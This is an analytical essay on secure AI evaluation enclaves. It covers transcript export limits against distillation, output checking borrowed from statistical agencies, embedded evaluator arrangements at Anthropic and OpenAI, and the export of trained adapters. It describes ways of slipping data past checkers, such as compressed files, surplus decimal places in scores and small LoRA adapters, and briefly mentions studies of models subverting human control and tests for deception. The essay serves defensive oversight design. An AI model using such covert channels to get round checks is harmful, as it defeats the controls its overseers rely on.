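Suppose a team runs an evaluation of 280 million tokens, about the size of HAL's logs for one model, and asks to export the scores and 50 complete transcripts. The scores for 2,400 attempts take up about a megabyte, and the transcripts take up 20 megabytes. More than 98% of the text would stay inside the enclave, but the exported transcripts would contain 5 million tokens, the low estimate for the whole s1 training set.

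That comparison somewhat overstates the risk, because the model may have written only a quarter of each transcript, and 50 long tasks offer less variety than 1,000 maths problems. But the team could have picked the 50 best transcripts out of 2,400. Unrestricted generation makes such selection easy, and selection mattered a great deal for s1, so an export limit should be much lower than a limit on generation.

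Excerpts are usually enough to illustrate a finding. Fifty excerpts of 1,000 tokens, each showing where an agent went wrong, contain 1% as much text as 50 full transcripts averaging 100,000 tokens. Even these excerpts could help someone copy a very narrow skill.

The limit also has to apply to the text's uncompressed size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) notes that the common compression program gzip shrinks most text to about a third of its size, and that methods based on language models can shrink it to about a tenth. A 10-megabyte file could therefore hold 7.5 million tokens with gzip, or 25 million with a language model. When the researchers had a model rewrite its answers briefly before compressing them, the result was about 3% of the original size. The rewriting changes the wording, but that may not matter to someone copying the model. The simplest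 defence is to refuse compressed and encrypted files.

In another of their experiments, a small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem, asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its approach, and then revised its answer. Opus's replies contained at most ten bits of information. On the easier tests, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed and Opus had solved. But it still solved 19% to 67% of them when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement seems to have come from thinking again, with little help from Opus. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that so few bits can defeat an export limit.

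Someone could also hide text in numbers. A score with 15 decimal places can hide about 6 bytes of data, so 4,000 scores could carry 25 kilobytes. With the best compression, that is about 60,000 tokens, or six to twelve worked solutions. Rounding the scores to two decimal places removes most of this capacity. A large file of unrounded numbers, such as activations, is much more worrying.

### How statistical agencies check outputs

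Researchers who use confidential official records already work under similar rules. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020) describes the secure centre in Luxembourg run by Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. A researcher visits the centre, works with detailed records, and asks the manager to release specific results. The manager releases them or rejects them as too risky. Such centres typically block internet access and stop researchers from copying data out.

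Many of these centres group their controls under five headings known as the Five Safes. The middle column below follows the definitions in the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*, and the right-hand column applies them to an AI enclave.

| Control | Confidential records | AI enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Staff treat the data to protect confidentiality | The interface shows only what the project needs |
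| Safe projects | Data owners approve research for the public good | A reviewer checks the research plan |
| Safe people | Researchers have training and authorisation | Named researchers sign a contract |
| Safe settings | A secure laboratory prevents unauthorised use | Researchers can't remove weights or files themselves |
| Safe outputs | Staff screen and approve results | Checkers approve each export |

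The checkers look for results that reveal something about a person. A single table can do this by showing that one person with unusual characteristics has a rare illness. Two tables that are harmless separately can also do it when combined. If the highest salary among people aged 18 to 23 is €25,000, and the highest among people aged 18 to 24 is €35,000, then some 24-year-old earns €35,000.

OpenSAFELY, a British service for research on patient health records, has published unusually detailed figures on this work. Its *Review process for release requests* describes two trained checkers independently reviewing each file and approving it, approving it subject to changes, or rejecting it. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind the service, calls the process "Airlock". Approved files move to a server outside the secure environment, and the system records every change the checkers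 request.

The workload has been manageable. Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with the monthly number rising from under 10 to over 40. Half the requests contained five files or fewer. Reviewers timed 75 reviews. About 55% took less than 10 minutes and 95% took less than 30. If the average review takes 15 minutes and two checkers review each request, 40 requests a month take about 20 hours of checking in total.

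Researchers wait longer for a review than the review itself takes. The service sent a first reply to 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven, and researchers who have to make changes wait longer. A week's wait would be too long for the evaluators who had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* keeps demand down by telling researchers to request mostly final results. The same rule would suit an enclave if co-authors could discuss early results inside it.

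Software can speed up routine checks. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes a tool that flags statistics that need a closer look and those that are too risky to publish. People still approve the outputs. An enclave could use software to check tables in a fixed format and have a person review free text.

Strict export limits might even make enclaves easier to access. *ReLEAF* (2026), a study of data sharing in education, says that applications to use secure environments often take months. It describes a platform, MORF, that avoids the usual application process by releasing only standard measures such as accuracy and precision. An enclave could similarly offer scores-only access after an identity check and a short form. This would particularly help researchers who lack the backing of a well-known institution.

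### Where the comparison fails

A statistical table protects people's privacy by combining their data, and it generally reveals less about each person as it includes more people. A transcript doesn't have this protection, because the developer wants to protect the text itself. A checker can't remove the sensitive part of a worked solution and leave the useful part, since the same reasoning is useful both to a reader and to someone trying to copy the model.

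Transcripts also take far longer to check than tables. The 50 transcripts in the example contain about 3.75 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 250 hours to read them, compared with two and a half hours for the 50 excerpts. In *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide for data services, Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) recommend checking statistics instead of whole papers and say there are few guidelines for checking qualitative material.

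Their guide also assumes that researchers aren't deliberately hiding information in their files, and they say there is good evidence for this. Most applicants to an AI enclave will probably be honest too, but the enclave exists partly to stop people who only pretend to be researchers. Its checkers therefore have to look for information hidden in compressed files and surplus decimal places, which statisticians mostly don't have to do.

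An enclave operator has an easier job than a statistics office in one respect. A single table that identifies a patient is already a serious breach, whereas a single transcript is of little use to most copiers. The risk from transcripts comes from accumulation, so the operator can control much of it by adding up what each team has taken out. A statistics office has no such simple total. If it checks a new table against every pair of earlier ones, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tables, and Green, Ritchie and Smith call the general problem unsolvable in theory.

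A few secure centres already limit how much material researchers may take out and don't check everything. Green and colleagues say nobody knows how effective this is. The approach seems to suit transcripts better than patient records, though a size limit alone would still let through a short description of a working attack.

### What outsiders can no longer check

If the transcripts stay inside the enclave, readers have to trust the team that scored them. HAL's team found a serious error by going through its own logs, and because it published them, other people can look for errors it missed. An enclave could let another approved team re-examine the stored transcripts. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file with the results, so the later team could confirm that nobody had altered the files. But far fewer people would apply for access than would download a public dataset,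 and nobody could recheck the scores once the enclave deleted the transcripts.

Researchers would also publish fewer examples. A team that can export only a few excerpts may choose the most dramatic ones, and readers may conclude that the model always behaves that way. The enclave's software could reduce this problem by choosing half the excerpts at random.

The most serious drawback is that evaluators can lose independence. If the developer runs the export check, an evaluator who finds a major fault needs the developer's permission to show the evidence. Statistical services face a milder version of this problem when a data owner asks to see results before release. Green and colleagues advise a service to find out whether the owner can refuse a release or only comment on it, and what the owner is checking for. They recommend keeping the owner's role advisory as far as possible.

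### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both began bringing outside evaluators into their offices in late 2026. The evaluators get access to internal systems as well as models, so these arrangements are broader than an enclave, but they raise the same question about what evaluators may take out.

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like" access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish all its safety evidence because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their own evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work at Anthropic's offices on company equipment and that Anthropic can require some redactions.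 Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to withhold most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

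On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could disagree with Anthropic in public despite the redaction right, but the redactions kept readers from judging much of the underlying evidence for themselves.

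METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, needed much less secrecy. Except where noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The October assessment covered how Anthropic develops its models, information that competitors would presumably find more useful.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four embedded assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

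| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a public report, with redactions |
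| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's pilot comes closest to the enclave described here. Its staff will work on OpenAI's devices, read the models' raw reasoning and a large number of past transcripts, and use some of their own tools, while OpenAI pays for the computing. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and can hear disputes. The published terms set no limit on how much text the models may generate or how much of it the report may quote.

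Apollo Research has some protection against self-serving redactions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

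Critics say the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

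A more basic objection is that even when a trusted evaluator has full access, their verdict is a poor substitute for seeing the evidence if experts disagree about how to interpret it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

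An enclave operator can reduce the conflict by separating the check against distillation from the developer's wider interest in secrecy. A table of failure rates and 50 short excerpts carry little risk of helping someone copy the model, even if they embarrass the developer. Checkers employed by a university or a public body could approve such a release under published rules, and the developer could comment on it but not block it. If the developer wanted to withhold something for another reason, it would have to state that reason, and the researchers could report it.

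### Trained models as exports

Counting the text that leaves the enclave does not help when researchers train a model inside it and ask to take the model out. The model's weights can carry much of what it learned from the teacher's transcripts without containing any of them.

The file can often be small. An adapter is a set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. The common LoRA method leaves each large grid of weights in the model unchanged, trains two thin grids, and adds their product to the original. If the original grid is 8,192 by 8,192, it has 67 million weights, while two thin grids with a width of 16 have 262,144 in total. If a model has 80 layers with four such grids in each, the whole adapter has about 84 million weights and takes up 168 megabytes at 2 bytes per weight. With a width of 1, it takes up about 10 megabytes, though it may learn less.

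A team could therefore train an open model on all 280 million tokens from the earlier example, which take up 1.1 gigabytes as text, and leave with an adapter 15% of that size. The open model is already available outside, so the team needs to take only the adapter. A checker can estimate the number of tokens in a text file by dividing its size in bytes by four, but the same calculation on an adapter would give no useful information about its contents.

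The same problem arises with a reward model trained on the teacher's grades, because it goes on working outside the enclave.

Secure centres for confidential data have struggled for years with how to handle trained models. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) observes that people have to take a model out of the centre to use it, and that the existing checks are unsuitable for models. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) warns that keeping models inside prevents other researchers from reproducing results. It offers software that attacks a trained model to test whether the model reveals its training data.

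That software addresses a hospital's concern that a model has memorised a patient's record. An AI developer is concerned instead that a student model has learned a general skill, which it can do without memorising any single transcript. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical protection for personal data, would offer little help for the same reason. It limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, but a student model learns from thousands of transcripts together.

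A better test would measure the skill directly. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to test whether a release depends on one person's data by comparing versions made with and without it. An enclave could likewise train one adapter with the teacher's outputs and one without, then compare the two on a range of tasks. If the adapter trained with the teacher's outputs does much better at maths, it carries some of the teacher's maths ability.

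A negative result would be less informative. Brännvall and colleagues stress that a test may find nothing because it is too weak, and they want every test report to state the smallest effect the test could detect. On a test of 198 questions, like the science test used for s1, the margin of error at a score of 50% is about 7 percentage points. The s1 student gained 7.6 points on that test, so a real improvement of that size would barely exceed the margin of error. A negative result also wouldn't rule out gains in skills that nobody thought to test.

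Nobody can withdraw weights released by mistake, because people can copy them indefinitely. It would be safer to let small probes out after a check and keep larger trained models inside the enclave unless the developer agrees to release them. Other researchers could send questions to a model that stayed inside, and the operator could shut off access if something went wrong, though every answer would count as exported text. If a team deliberately trained a bad habit into a test model, it could publish the training code and settings so that another approved team could rebuild the model inside the enclave.
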